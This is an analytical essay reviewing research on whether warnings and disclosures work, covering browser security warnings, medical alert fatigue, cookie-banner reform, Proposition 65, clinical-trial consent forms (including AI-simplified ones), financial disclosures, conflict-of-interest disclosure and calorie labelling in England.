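Many security experts once thought that warning people was hopeless. In some laboratory studies, 90% or more of participants ignored warnings about unsafe connections, although in one of these studies over 40% said that being in a laboratory had influenced them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) instead examined how people responded to more than 25 million warnings during ordinary browsing in Firefox and Chrome.

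Malware warnings appear for sites that could infect the computer, and phishing warnings for sites that try to trick people into handing over passwords. Certificate warnings appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity. Somebody may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has only set something up badly. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked past.

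| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% | Very rare |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% | Very rare |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% | Probably common |

Most people heeded the warnings that were nearly always right, and in both browsers they were much more likely to ignore the kind that was often wrong. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the warnings also differed in wording and in the danger they described, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of false alarms.

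The 37-point gap between the two browsers has several possible causes. Firefox stored a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warning. That user would ignore one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox and nine of ten (90%) in Chrome. Repeated warnings may also have made Chrome users pay less attention. Chrome also did not let people click past certificate warnings on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

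When Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice more prominent, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. But Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings that appeared more often. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that they advised limiting the number of warnings.

Technical skill doesn't seem to make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for those on Windows. People testing the newest daily version of Chrome clicked past 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and Akhawe and Felt assumed that users of test versions were more skilled. Experts may have had good reasons to continue, such as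 investigating a dangerous site, but Linux itself gives no special protection against phishing.

### Doctors who override drug alerts

Across many studies, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts from software that checks prescriptions and recommends care, even though doctors should be better than most people at judging the warnings they receive and a mistake can injure a patient. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. One was overload, in which clinicians receive too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other was habituation, which the researchers called desensitisation.

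The records covered about 1.3 million reminders, such as notices that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about allergies or dangerous drug combinations. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug alerts. The acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, which suggests that a heavy workload was not the cause.

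On these figures, adding reminders can quickly become self-defeating. Suppose a clinician receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder cuts the acceptance rate by 30%, to 14%, so the clinician accepts only 0.56 per visit and the patient gets slightly less of the recommended care. This estimate is uncertain, because the fall in acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%, and at 18% the patient would still get more of the recommended care with a fourth reminder. The study also did not change how many reminders any clinician received. It compared clinicians who received different numbers, so some other difference between their patients may explain the fall.

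About a quarter of the reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts had already gone to the same clinician about the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. Ancker and colleagues treat a repeated alert as something close to a false alarm, which is different from habituation. A doctor who has already considered a drug combination and decided that it is safe learns nothing from seeing the alert again. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeated reminders when they had overridden the first one, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it.

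Ancker and colleagues tested habituation more directly by tracking clinicians' acceptance of six new reminders. If repetition alone made clinicians less responsive, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the flu vaccination reminder followed that pattern, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

This counts against simple habituation, but six reminders are not many. These clinicians also saw thousands of alerts a year, so they may already have been habituated to any new reminder in a familiar format. In an earlier study of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, acceptance did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

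Expertise can also lead people to reject more alerts. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, though they still accepted fewer than 1%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that physicians' greater training in pharmacology may partly explain the difference. Many overrides are medically correct, so a low acceptance rate may mean only that the software often interrupts unnecessarily, not that patients are at risk.

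Later research gives similar reasons for alert fatigue. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Of these, 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 reported positive ones. Staff often ignored alarms after too many false ones, and sometimes switched them off. Alerts can also come at the wrong time. A hospital doctor quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for one purpose and having no interest in an alert about something else. The reminders in the New York study also usually appeared when clinicians opened a chart.

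Possible remedies include ranking alerts by severity and using machine learning to withhold alerts that a particular doctor always rejects. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review of drug-safety alerts, reports that these methods have proved feasible, but only in studies at single sites.

### Two governments respond

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting the number of cookie banners as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Some uses of cookies would no longer need consent. For the rest, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, browsers would have to let people set their preferences and send them to websites automatically. All websites except news media would have to accept these signals.

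The EU's member states have rejected the browser signals. Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem*, writes that governments feared news publishers would lose advertising income, and that Google had encouraged this fear. Kollnig, who has worked on this kind of technology, replies that a similar signal has operated in California since 2020 without destroying online advertising. But California's signal covers only the sale and sharing of data, so it doesn't show how much a broader European signal would cost publishers.

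The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), it drops the browser signals but would exempt more cookies from consent, including some that measure a site's audience or keep a device secure. Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit* reports that people could refuse with one click, and that a site would then have to wait four months before asking again for the same purpose, instead of the six the Commission had proposed. Someone who keeps refusing could therefore get three requests a year from each site instead of two, or 300 instead of 200 if they regularly visit 100 such sites.

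None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must agree on its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. Its members have proposed 1,840 amendments, and Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?* reports that the lead negotiators want committee votes before February 2027.

California has a different problem, because its law encourages warnings about very small risks. Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. For cancer, businesses must generally warn people once the exposure would cause one extra case among 100,000 people over a lifetime. A business that leaves out a required warning can face penalties of up to $2,500 a day, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law. A business that gives an unnecessary warning risks much less. As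 a result, near-identical warnings appear in many places, including on furniture and in parking garages, and readers can't easily tell which dangers are serious.

Since 2018, businesses have been able to use a short form that mentions cancer or reproductive harm without naming a chemical. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, the short form must name at least one chemical for each kind of harm it mentions, and businesses have until January 2028 to switch. This should discourage businesses from adding a warning just in case, since they will have to identify a specific chemical. But shoppers still can't tell from a chemical's name how large the risk is, and the threshold for giving a warning has not changed.

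### Separating frequency, design and false alarms

The evidence is strongest for the effect of design. Utz and colleagues changed what people agreed to by changing a banner they saw only once, so design can matter a great deal even without repetition. The best evidence on frequency is the app-store experiment, in which people obeyed the warnings less as they saw more of them, and varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. The clinicians' records are a reason not to assume that every repeated notice loses its effect in the same way.

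The effect of false alarms is harder to separate from the effects of repetition and appearance. Certificate warnings were less reliable than malware warnings but also looked different, and the less informative drug alerts were also repeats. A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same number of identical-looking warnings, with half of them false for one group and 90% false for the other. A third group could receive fewer warnings, half of them false, to measure the effect of frequency separately.

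Regulators would benefit from knowing the answer, because a more striking design can make an unreliable warning more costly. In the earlier example, where only five of the 50 warnings are real, a design that made people heed them all would cost each person $250 in trouble to avoid $200 in losses. Removing 40 of the harmless warnings would make the remaining ten worth heeding again.

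## Whether readers understand the information and act on it

Joining a clinical trial is a better test of whether people understand disclosures than buying software. A member of staff hands over the consent form, usually talks it through and asks for a signature, so most participants have at least seen it. They also have good reason to care what it says, because the trial may give them an unproven drug.

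American rules for federally funded research require the consent form to cover the study's purpose, length and procedures, its foreseeable risks and possible benefits, any alternative treatments, how the researchers will protect confidentiality, and the right to refuse or leave without penalty. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, list five elements of consent: voluntariness, the capacity to decide, disclosure, understanding and the decision itself. The form provides the disclosure and the signature records a decision, but researchers have to test understanding separately.

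### What trial participants understand

Researchers usually test understanding with an interview or a questionnaire after the person has agreed to take part. One questionnaire, the QuIC (Quality of Informed Consent), asks people whether they agree with statements about their trial. *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences* reports the answers of 15 people in research on diabetes in pregnancy. All 15 said they had known they were joining a trial. But none correctly disagreed with the statement that all the treatments and procedures in it were standard for their condition; 13 agreed and two were unsure.

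Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies, which covered 135 groups of participants or their parents and guardians. The table gives some of their estimates.

| What participants had to understand or do | Share who succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could leave at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
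| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

Randomization means that chance decides which treatment each person gets. Someone who doesn't understand this may believe that a doctor picked the treatment to suit them. About 38% of participants also had a "therapeutic misconception", which here meant not realizing that the treatment might not work.

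A participant needs to understand several of these things at once. If understanding of risks, randomization and the right to withdraw were independent, about 26% of people would understand all three (0.670 × 0.521 × 0.758). The share could be as high as 52% if everyone who understood randomization also understood the other two. The pooled figures don't show the actual share because they come from different sets of studies.

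Even the single figures may be too high, because some people guess correctly. Suppose a share k of people know the answer to a true-or-false question and everyone else guesses. The share who answer correctly is then k + (1 − k)/2, so 76% correct answers would mean only 52% knew. Many questionnaires reduce guessing by letting people answer "unsure". But Tam and colleagues found that people scored lower on the right to withdraw, the study's purpose and naming a risk when they had to answer in their own words.

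The results also vary a lot between trials. In *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* (2025), 80 men who had joined or declined a prostate cancer trial answered the same kind of questionnaire. More than 80% understood randomization, the least understood item in the pooled figures, but fewer than half answered correctly about the trial's risks and the unproven nature of what it was testing. The studies that Tam and colleagues pooled questioned people anywhere from within an hour of consent to years afterwards, and people questioned later were less likely to be able to name a risk. They may have forgotten the risks but still have weighed them properly when they made their decision.

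Participants' understanding had not improved over 30 years on any of the measures, despite many attempts to improve consent. Tam and colleagues suggest that people may already understand as much as they ever will, that trials may have become harder to explain, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement. *PLoS ONE* published an updated meta-analysis in 2024 but later retracted it (*Retraction*, 2025), so its newer figures cannot be used here.

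### Shorter consent forms

Consent forms could be much shorter. Those for the late-stage trials of COVID-19 vaccines averaged more than 8,000 words, and about 54% of American adults read below a sixth-grade level (age 11 or 12). Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) give both figures in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, in which they tested how much shortening the forms helps.

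Researchers started with a 21-page form that Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a trial of a stroke drug. They rewrote it in 14 pages, with simpler words, shorter sentences, tables of risks and timelines of clinic visits. They also made a 3-page version based on a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed in 2024. Then they randomly assigned 334 members of an online survey panel to read one of the three, imagine being a patient and answer 14 questions without looking back at the form.

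| | 21 pages | 14 pages | 3 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomization | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Readers of the 14-page form answered about two more questions correctly, out of 14, than readers of the original. The forms differed in length, wording and layout, so we can't tell from the trial which change helped. The two shorter forms had similar reading levels, which suggests that the 3-page form did worse because it omitted or covered too briefly some of what the questions tested. Its readers still did at least as well as readers of the original, with a fifth of the words. The 3-page form might therefore be the better choice for people with many other documents to read.

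People who read the original form got about a third of the answers wrong, but nearly all of them felt well informed (last row of the table). Researchers who measure a form's success by how informed readers feel may therefore overestimate how well readers understand it.

These were healthy people answering questions about an imaginary decision, and they knew that the researchers would test their comprehension. The largest test with real patients found no gain from a shorter form. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, worked with 154 clinics recruiting for START, an international trial of when to begin treatment for HIV. Half the clinics used a 5,927-word form and half used a 1,821-word one. Of the 4,229 participants who completed the survey, 82% of those with the long form and 80.2% of those with the short one understood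 randomization. Total comprehension scores did not differ significantly either.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. START's short form was still at a ninth-grade reading level, only about one grade easier than the long one, while Emanuel and colleagues cut theirs from nearly the eleventh grade to below the sixth. The START patients also talked to staff, who at 74 of the clinics usually spent an hour or more explaining the trial, and a good conversation could make up for a bad form. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed 54 ways of improving consent and found better forms and longer discussions the most promising. Videos and other multimedia did not reliably help.

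START's short form was still useful. It left out about 4,100 words, which would take an adult about 17 minutes to read, and participants understood just as much. Shortening forms this way doesn't fix poor understanding, but it does reduce the total amount of disclosure people are asked to read.

### Forms that AI writes

Language models can simplify forms almost for free, and researchers have begun to test them. One study in *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to summarize consent forms for cancer trials. More than 80% of the people surveyed said the summaries improved their understanding. This is weak evidence that they understood more, given how many readers of the 21-page form felt well informed. The model also made errors when it went beyond the original text.

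Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models*, used Mistral 8x22B to write whole consent forms and assessed how readable, understandable and actionable the forms were. These scores help compare drafts, but a form can score well and still leave a patient believing that the doctor chose the treatment.

Somebody also has to check that the simplified text leaves out nothing important. In *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* (2024), a plain-language expert rewrote four sections of a cancer-trial form by hand, and two oncologists confirmed that the result was accurate and complete. An AI summary needs the same check, followed by a test like Emanuel's, in which people read either the summary or the original and answer the same questions. Newer models probably make fewer errors than GPT-4 did, but that alone won't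 show whether patients learn more from their summaries.

### Privacy notices against mortgage forms

Outside medicine, two experiments on simplification seem to contradict each other. The first is *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), by Omri Ben-Shahar, who co-wrote the critique that opened this debate, and his colleague Adam Chilton. They had a market research firm run an online survey about risky sexual behavior, presented as part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, people saw one of six privacy notices, while a control group saw a blank screen. The notices had the same content but followed recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and active language, to different degrees. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes an early version of the experiment.

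The privacy notice in Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment warned that the researchers would sell people's answers, give them to insurance companies and not store them securely. Simplifying the notice had little or no effect on whether people understood it, what rights they expected to have or how much they revealed about their sex lives. Public Citizen's *Ben-Shahar & Chilton Study Finds Simplifying Privacy Disclosures Doesn’t Help* reports that the experiment also tested short warning boxes listing only the least expected practices. People were satisfied with the policy, including those who had seen a blank screen.

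Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such notices were useless, so the two researchers circulated their paper before collecting any data, which made it harder to adjust the method to get the answer they expected. Ben-Shahar (2017) later told a congressional committee that decades of attempts at simplification had failed.

Lacko and Pappalardo, economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), got a very different result with mortgages. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), they showed 819 recent mortgage customers either the forms then in use or a prototype they had designed, and asked them questions about the loan. On average, people with the existing forms answered 61% of the questions correctly, and people with the prototype answered 80% correctly.

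People who used the existing forms often misunderstood terms that cost borrowers a lot of money. Half couldn't correctly identify the loan amount, and about two thirds didn't recognize that they would owe a penalty if they refinanced within two years. The prototype put such facts in one place and stated them directly.

The biggest difference between the two experiments is the task. Lacko and Pappalardo's mortgage customers had the form in front of them and had to use it to answer questions. The people in Ben-Shahar and Chilton's privacy experiment had come to take a survey and could ignore the notice that came before it. Suppose a better form raises understanding by 19 points among people who study it, but not among people who don't. If only one person in ten studies it, the average rises by 1.9 points. An experiment could easily miss an effect that small, so both results can be right.

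The stakes may also have differed. Mortgage customers know that a loan can go wrong, while people filling in an online survey may assume that nobody will connect their answers to their names, despite any warning in the notice. Another difference is that the privacy experiment measured behavior, since people had to decide how much to reveal, whereas nobody in the mortgage experiment took out a loan.

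Careless reading can't explain every failure. The law school's account also describes an experiment by Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz with 1,441 American users of email and social media. Some read a vague privacy policy about Google's automated scanning of emails or Facebook's facial recognition, and others read a much more explicit one. They seem to have read closely, but the wording made no measurable difference to their views. Many thought they had authorized practices they found highly intrusive, even after reading language that lawyers considered too vague to authorize them. Strahilevitz suggests that people rely on their experience of how companies behave. If so, clearer drafting helps little, because readers have already assumed what the policy allows.

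Experiments on other terms suggest that the kind of simplification matters. The British government commissioned six online experiments from the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies behavioral research to policy. In the guide that followed, the team recommends presenting key terms as frequently asked questions, adding icons and giving information in short chunks at the right time (Behavioural Insights Team, 2019). Readers can find an answer more easily under a heading phrased as their question, and they don't have to read the rest. The team lists shortening the full terms and using simpler language among the techniques with mixed evidence.

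### From understanding to borrowing

People can fully understand a form without changing what they do. At an FTC workshop, Tamar Krishnamurti of Carnegie Mellon University presented a consent form designed around patients' needs. Readers engaged with it much more, but the slides in the FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016) show no differences in critical decision factors.

Loans are a good place to look for changes in behavior because lenders keep exact records. Lawmakers have also tried some blunt messages about loans. Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that payday lenders, which make small loans to last borrowers until their next wage, must tell customers that the loans won't solve their long-term problems.

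Bertrand and Morse tested more specific messages in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011). Borrowers at 77 shops of a national payday chain received their cash in envelopes, some of which carried extra information. One version compared the loan's APR with the rates on other kinds of credit. Another added up the dollar fees for a borrower who kept renewing the loan and compared them with the cost of the same debt on a credit card.

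Payday loan costs might be easier to understand in dollars than as an APR. At $15 per $100, borrowing $300 for two weeks costs $45. The APR is 15% × 26, or 390%, which means little to someone who plans to repay in two weeks. If the borrower keeps renewing the loan for three months, the fees come to about $270, almost as much as the loan itself. Information that emphasized how these fees add up reduced the frequency of payday borrowing by about 11% over the next four months.

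That is roughly one loan in nine, or $45 saved by someone who would otherwise have taken out nine such loans. Printing an envelope costs a few cents, so the message easily pays for itself if the borrower was better off without the ninth loan. The lender's records can't confirm that, because they don't show whether a customer borrowed from a rival or missed a bill instead. Most borrowers also carried on much as before, which both critics and defenders of disclosure could cite.

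Messages to credit card holders have done less. For *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (2017), Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg worked with a Mexican bank to send randomly assigned messages to a population of more than 160,000 indebted cardholders. Some messages showed cardholders their interest rate in a prominent format, similar to what American lending law requires. Others gave a warning meant to correct overconfidence, or compared cardholders with other customers. The interest-rate message had no effect on debt, default, account closings or credit scores, and the warnings and comparisons had modest effects at best.

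A null result from so many people deserves more weight than one from a small survey, because a large benefit from the message would have been visible in the results. With 20,000 people in each of two groups and a default rate of 20%, for example, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.8 percentage points.

The CARD Act, a 2009 US law, required credit card statements to show how much interest a customer would save by paying off the balance in 36 months instead of making only the minimum payment. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues used data on 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. The share of account holders who paid the 36-month amount rose by about half a percentage point, and the researchers found no evidence that overall payments changed.

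The same law also limited the fees that card companies could charge. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the law saved consumers $11.9 billion a year, mainly through those limits, and they found no sign that companies made up the lost fees with higher interest or lent less. This is unusually direct evidence on whether to require disclosure or regulate the conduct itself, because the law did both for the same customers at the same time. Limits may not work better than disclosure everywhere, since a regulator can easily cap hidden fees but couldn't set the right monthly payment for every household.

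The payday envelopes may have done better than the card statements because they reached borrowers when they took the money, while a statement arrives after the customer has spent it. The envelopes also corrected a specific mistake, which was to think of each fee separately. Many people who make small card payments may have no cash to pay more, and a message cannot change that. These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them by giving the same message to both kinds of borrower.

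### What consent is for

Judging disclosure by what people do afterward would miss one of its purposes. Tam and colleagues say informed consent has two goals, protecting participants from harm and respecting their autonomy, meaning their right to decide what happens to them. If a patient would join a trial whether or not anyone explained its risks, explaining them wouldn't change her decision or improve her outcome, but a doctor who didn't explain them would still have wronged her.

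This is a good reason to keep consent forms even though they rarely change anyone's mind. It is a much weaker defence of a 21-page form that leaves most readers unable to name the most common risk. Someone who doesn't know that their treatment will be chosen at random has not fully agreed to random assignment. Autonomy also allows people to decline the details, and many patients want information but don't want to make the decision themselves, so giving them a right to ask may respect them better than requiring them to read.

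Craswell argues that disclosures with different purposes need different criteria for success, but he says little about autonomy, partly because he considers the theory of how it applies to disclosure underdeveloped. Some aspects of autonomy can be measured, however. Grady and colleagues asked the START patients whether they could have refused to join, and measured how voluntary their decision had been. The answers didn't differ significantly between the two forms. In the pooled studies, people in low-income countries were less likely to understand that they could refuse or leave. Tam and colleagues suggest that some may be afraid to do so because their doctor might disapprove. A clearer form wouldn't help a patient who understands the right to leave but is afraid to use it.

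### Disclosures that make advice worse

Information can also leave people worse off. Cornelia Pechmann's delivery-price disclaimer, for instance, left people with fewer correct beliefs overall. In an earlier FTC experiment, *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), Lacko and Pappalardo asked more than 500 recent mortgage customers to compare loans. When a form disclosed what the broker earned, more people misjudged which loan was cheaper. The price already included the broker's pay, so disclosing it added no information about the total, but people tended to count it against the broker's loan.

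Disclosure can also change the behavior of the person who makes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, tested whether advisers who admit a conflict of interest feel freer to exaggerate. About 150 university students played estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely and then sent the estimators a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some of the estimators advised by the second group learned of this incentive.

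| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | about $16 | about $20 | about $24 |
| Average guess | about $14 | about $17 | about $18 |

Disclosure led the estimators to discount the advice by about $6 instead of $3, as intended. But the advisers raised their suggestions by $4, which more than offset the extra $3 discount. The estimators made higher guesses and larger errors than they would have if the conflict had not been disclosed, while the advisers earned more.

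If advisers exaggerate by an extra amount e after disclosing, and clients discount the advice by an extra amount d, disclosure protects clients better only when d is greater than e. Clients can't easily work out e, because they don't see what the adviser would have recommended without the disclosure. An experienced client who meets the same adviser repeatedly might learn to estimate it. The students in the jar experiment had little chance to learn this, and their advisers had no reputation or licence to lose.

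Later experiments found that the effect of disclosure depends heavily on the setting. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), found that people trusted conflicted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it. Once an adviser has admitted that he gains from a recommendation, turning it down can look like an accusation or a refusal to help him. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. A cooling-off period may therefore protect clients better than printing the disclosure in larger type.

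For *Patient Responses to Physician Disclosures of Industry Conflicts of Interest* (2021), Rose, Sah and colleagues sent nearly 2,000 patients letters before a clinic appointment, some of which disclosed the physician's payments from industry. Patients who got the disclosure knew more about the payments, but their trust in the physician did not change. The letters spared patients the awkwardness of hearing the disclosure face to face, which may be why they did no obvious harm. The experiment examined patients' reactions, so it doesn't show whether the physicians gave different advice.

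Advisers don't always respond to disclosure by exaggerating. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosing a conflict could make advice less biased where the adviser's profession had a strong norm of putting clients first. The students with the coin jar couldn't refuse the payment that created their conflict, but Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice in *Nothing to Declare* (2014). Advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid having one, so their clients got better advice without having to discount it.

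## Calorie labels: what buyers did and what menus did

Calorie counts on menus can work in two ways. A diner may see that a burger has 1,100 calories and order something else, or the restaurant may change the burger to avoid printing that number. Craswell would call the first a static effect and the second a dynamic one. Researchers have measured both for calorie labels, but rarely for contracts or consent forms.

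### What trials found about buyers

In *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence on buyers for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. They found 25 studies that compared food or drink with and without calorie labels, 16 of them in real restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. They estimate that labels lead adults to choose about 1.8% fewer calories, or 11 kcal less in a 600 kcal meal.

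That figure comes from 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants. Clarke and colleagues expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's choices vary, and found that labels lowered the energy people chose by 0.06 standard deviations on average. For British adults, they took the standard deviation of a meal to be 185 kcal, so the reduction is about 11 kcal (0.06 × 185), with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 15 kcal. They rate this evidence as high certainty, meaning they think further research is very unlikely to change their confidence in the estimate.

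Clarke and colleagues are much less sure about what people ate. They estimate that labels cut intake by 35 kcal, or 5.9%, but rate this evidence as low certainty because it comes from eight short laboratory studies, most of which had weaknesses in their methods. Six non-randomised studies followed labels in use for between two weeks and five years. Five found that people bought fewer calories, but Clarke and colleagues rate this evidence as very low certainty.

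The high rating applies to fairly short trials. None of the randomised studies of food choice exposed people to labels for more than 13 weeks, so they can't show whether diners stop noticing the numbers after a year or two. The main searches also ended in August 2021, before England's labelling law took effect.

The estimate has shrunk as evidence has accumulated. Cochrane's previous review, in 2018, estimated a reduction of about 47 kcal, with low certainty. A model of England's law based on that figure predicted that obesity would fall by only 0.31% over 20 years, so a reduction of 11 kcal would presumably reduce it by less.

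The new review did not assess how restaurants responded, and Clarke and colleagues list that as a subject for further research. Trials are poorly suited to the question because a restaurant has little reason to rewrite its menu for an experiment that lasts a few weeks.

### England's rule

Since 6 April 2022, restaurants, cafes, pubs and takeaways in England that belong to businesses with at least 250 employees have had to show the calories in each dish wherever customers choose their food. They must also state that adults need around 2,000 kcal a day. Alcoholic drinks and dishes on the menu for less than 30 days are exempt. The government wanted customers to choose lighter meals and businesses to offer them.

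Most outlets complied only in part. Researchers who visited them found that 80% showed some calorie information after the rule, up from 21% before it, but only 15% met every requirement. Essman, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and enforcement of mandatory calorie labelling regulations for the out-of-home sector*, interviewed 11 people from food businesses and trade bodies and nine local officials who enforced the rule. The officials prioritized urgent food safety problems and rarely received complaints about labels, which some of them took as a sign that businesses were complying.

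Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy*, surveyed 6,578 customers as they left 330 outlets in four parts of England. They surveyed about half in 2021 and the rest in 2022, after calorie labelling became mandatory. The average customer bought 1,007 kcal before the change. After adjusting for who the customers were and where and when they ate, Polden and colleagues estimated that purchases rose by 11 kcal per customer, which was not statistically significant.

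The labels did inform some people. The share who noticed calorie information rose from 16.5% to 31.8%, and, after the same kind of adjustment, customers underestimated the calories in their order by about 61 kcal less than before. But the share who said they used the information to decide what to buy rose only from 2.3% to 6.4%.

With so few people using them, labels can hardly change the average number of calories ordered. A 1.8% fall would be 18 kcal per customer. If the extra four label users in every hundred customers produced all of it, each would have had to order about 450 kcal less, almost half of a typical order. This is only a rough guide, because some people may respond to a number without realising it or mentioning it in a survey.

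Another survey included people in places without such a rule. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared England with Mexico, the rest of the UK and parts of Australia and Canada. The share of people in England who said nutrition information had led them to order something different rose from 15.2% in 2021 to 17.7% in 2022. That was 2.8 percentage points more than the change elsewhere, though a different order isn't necessarily lower in calories. People in England did not eat out less often, although the food industry had worried that labels would put customers off.

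### What the null results can rule out

The confidence intervals show how large a fall each English study could have missed. One was the exit survey, and two others used purchase records. *The impact of the English calorie labelling policy on the energy content* (Luick, Bandy and colleagues, 2024) used sales data from 142 workplace cafeterias run by one caterer. *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of about 7,500 people who recorded the food they bought away from home for 13 weeks before the rule and 34 after it. The study compared England with Scotland and Wales, where the rule didn't apply. It excluded chains from the Scottish and Welsh figures because many large chains had introduced labels across Britain.

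| Study | Calories bought before the rule | Estimated change (95% interval) | A 1.8% fall would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polden and colleagues | 1,007 per customer | +11 (−27 to +50) | −18 |
| Luick and colleagues | 233 per item | +1.6 (−1.0 to +4.2) | −4 |
| Kalbus and colleagues | 2,349 per person per week | −96 (−471 to +280) | −42 |

The panel study rules out only an immediate fall of more than about 20%. A fall of 42 kcal is well inside its interval, so the result does not refute the estimate from the trials. We should expect a fall smaller than 42 kcal, because large chains supplied only 922 of the 2,349 kcal, and 1.8% of 922 is about 17 kcal a week. The interval extends 376 kcal on either side of the estimate. It would have to be about nine times narrower to distinguish a fall of 42 kcal from no change, and 22 times narrower to distinguish a fall of 17 kcal.

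Kalbus and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed small effects because their data covered only a short period before the rule. They also had no calorie figures for 69% of the products, so they estimated these from similar products. They conclude that labels alone are unlikely to change what people buy significantly. That may well be true, but they can't distinguish a small benefit from none with these data.

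The exit survey is more informative. Its interval excludes falls of more than 27 kcal, so it is hard to reconcile with the 47 kcal in the 2018 review. It also fits poorly with the fall of 54 kcal per transaction that Polden and colleagues cite from *Changes in the calorie and nutrient content of purchased fast food meals*, which used sales data from 104 fast-food restaurants in three American states. But the exit survey had no control group, and its first interviews took place shortly after England lifted its COVID-19 restrictions. If people were ordering larger meals by 2022 for some other reason, that could have hidden a fall due to the labels.

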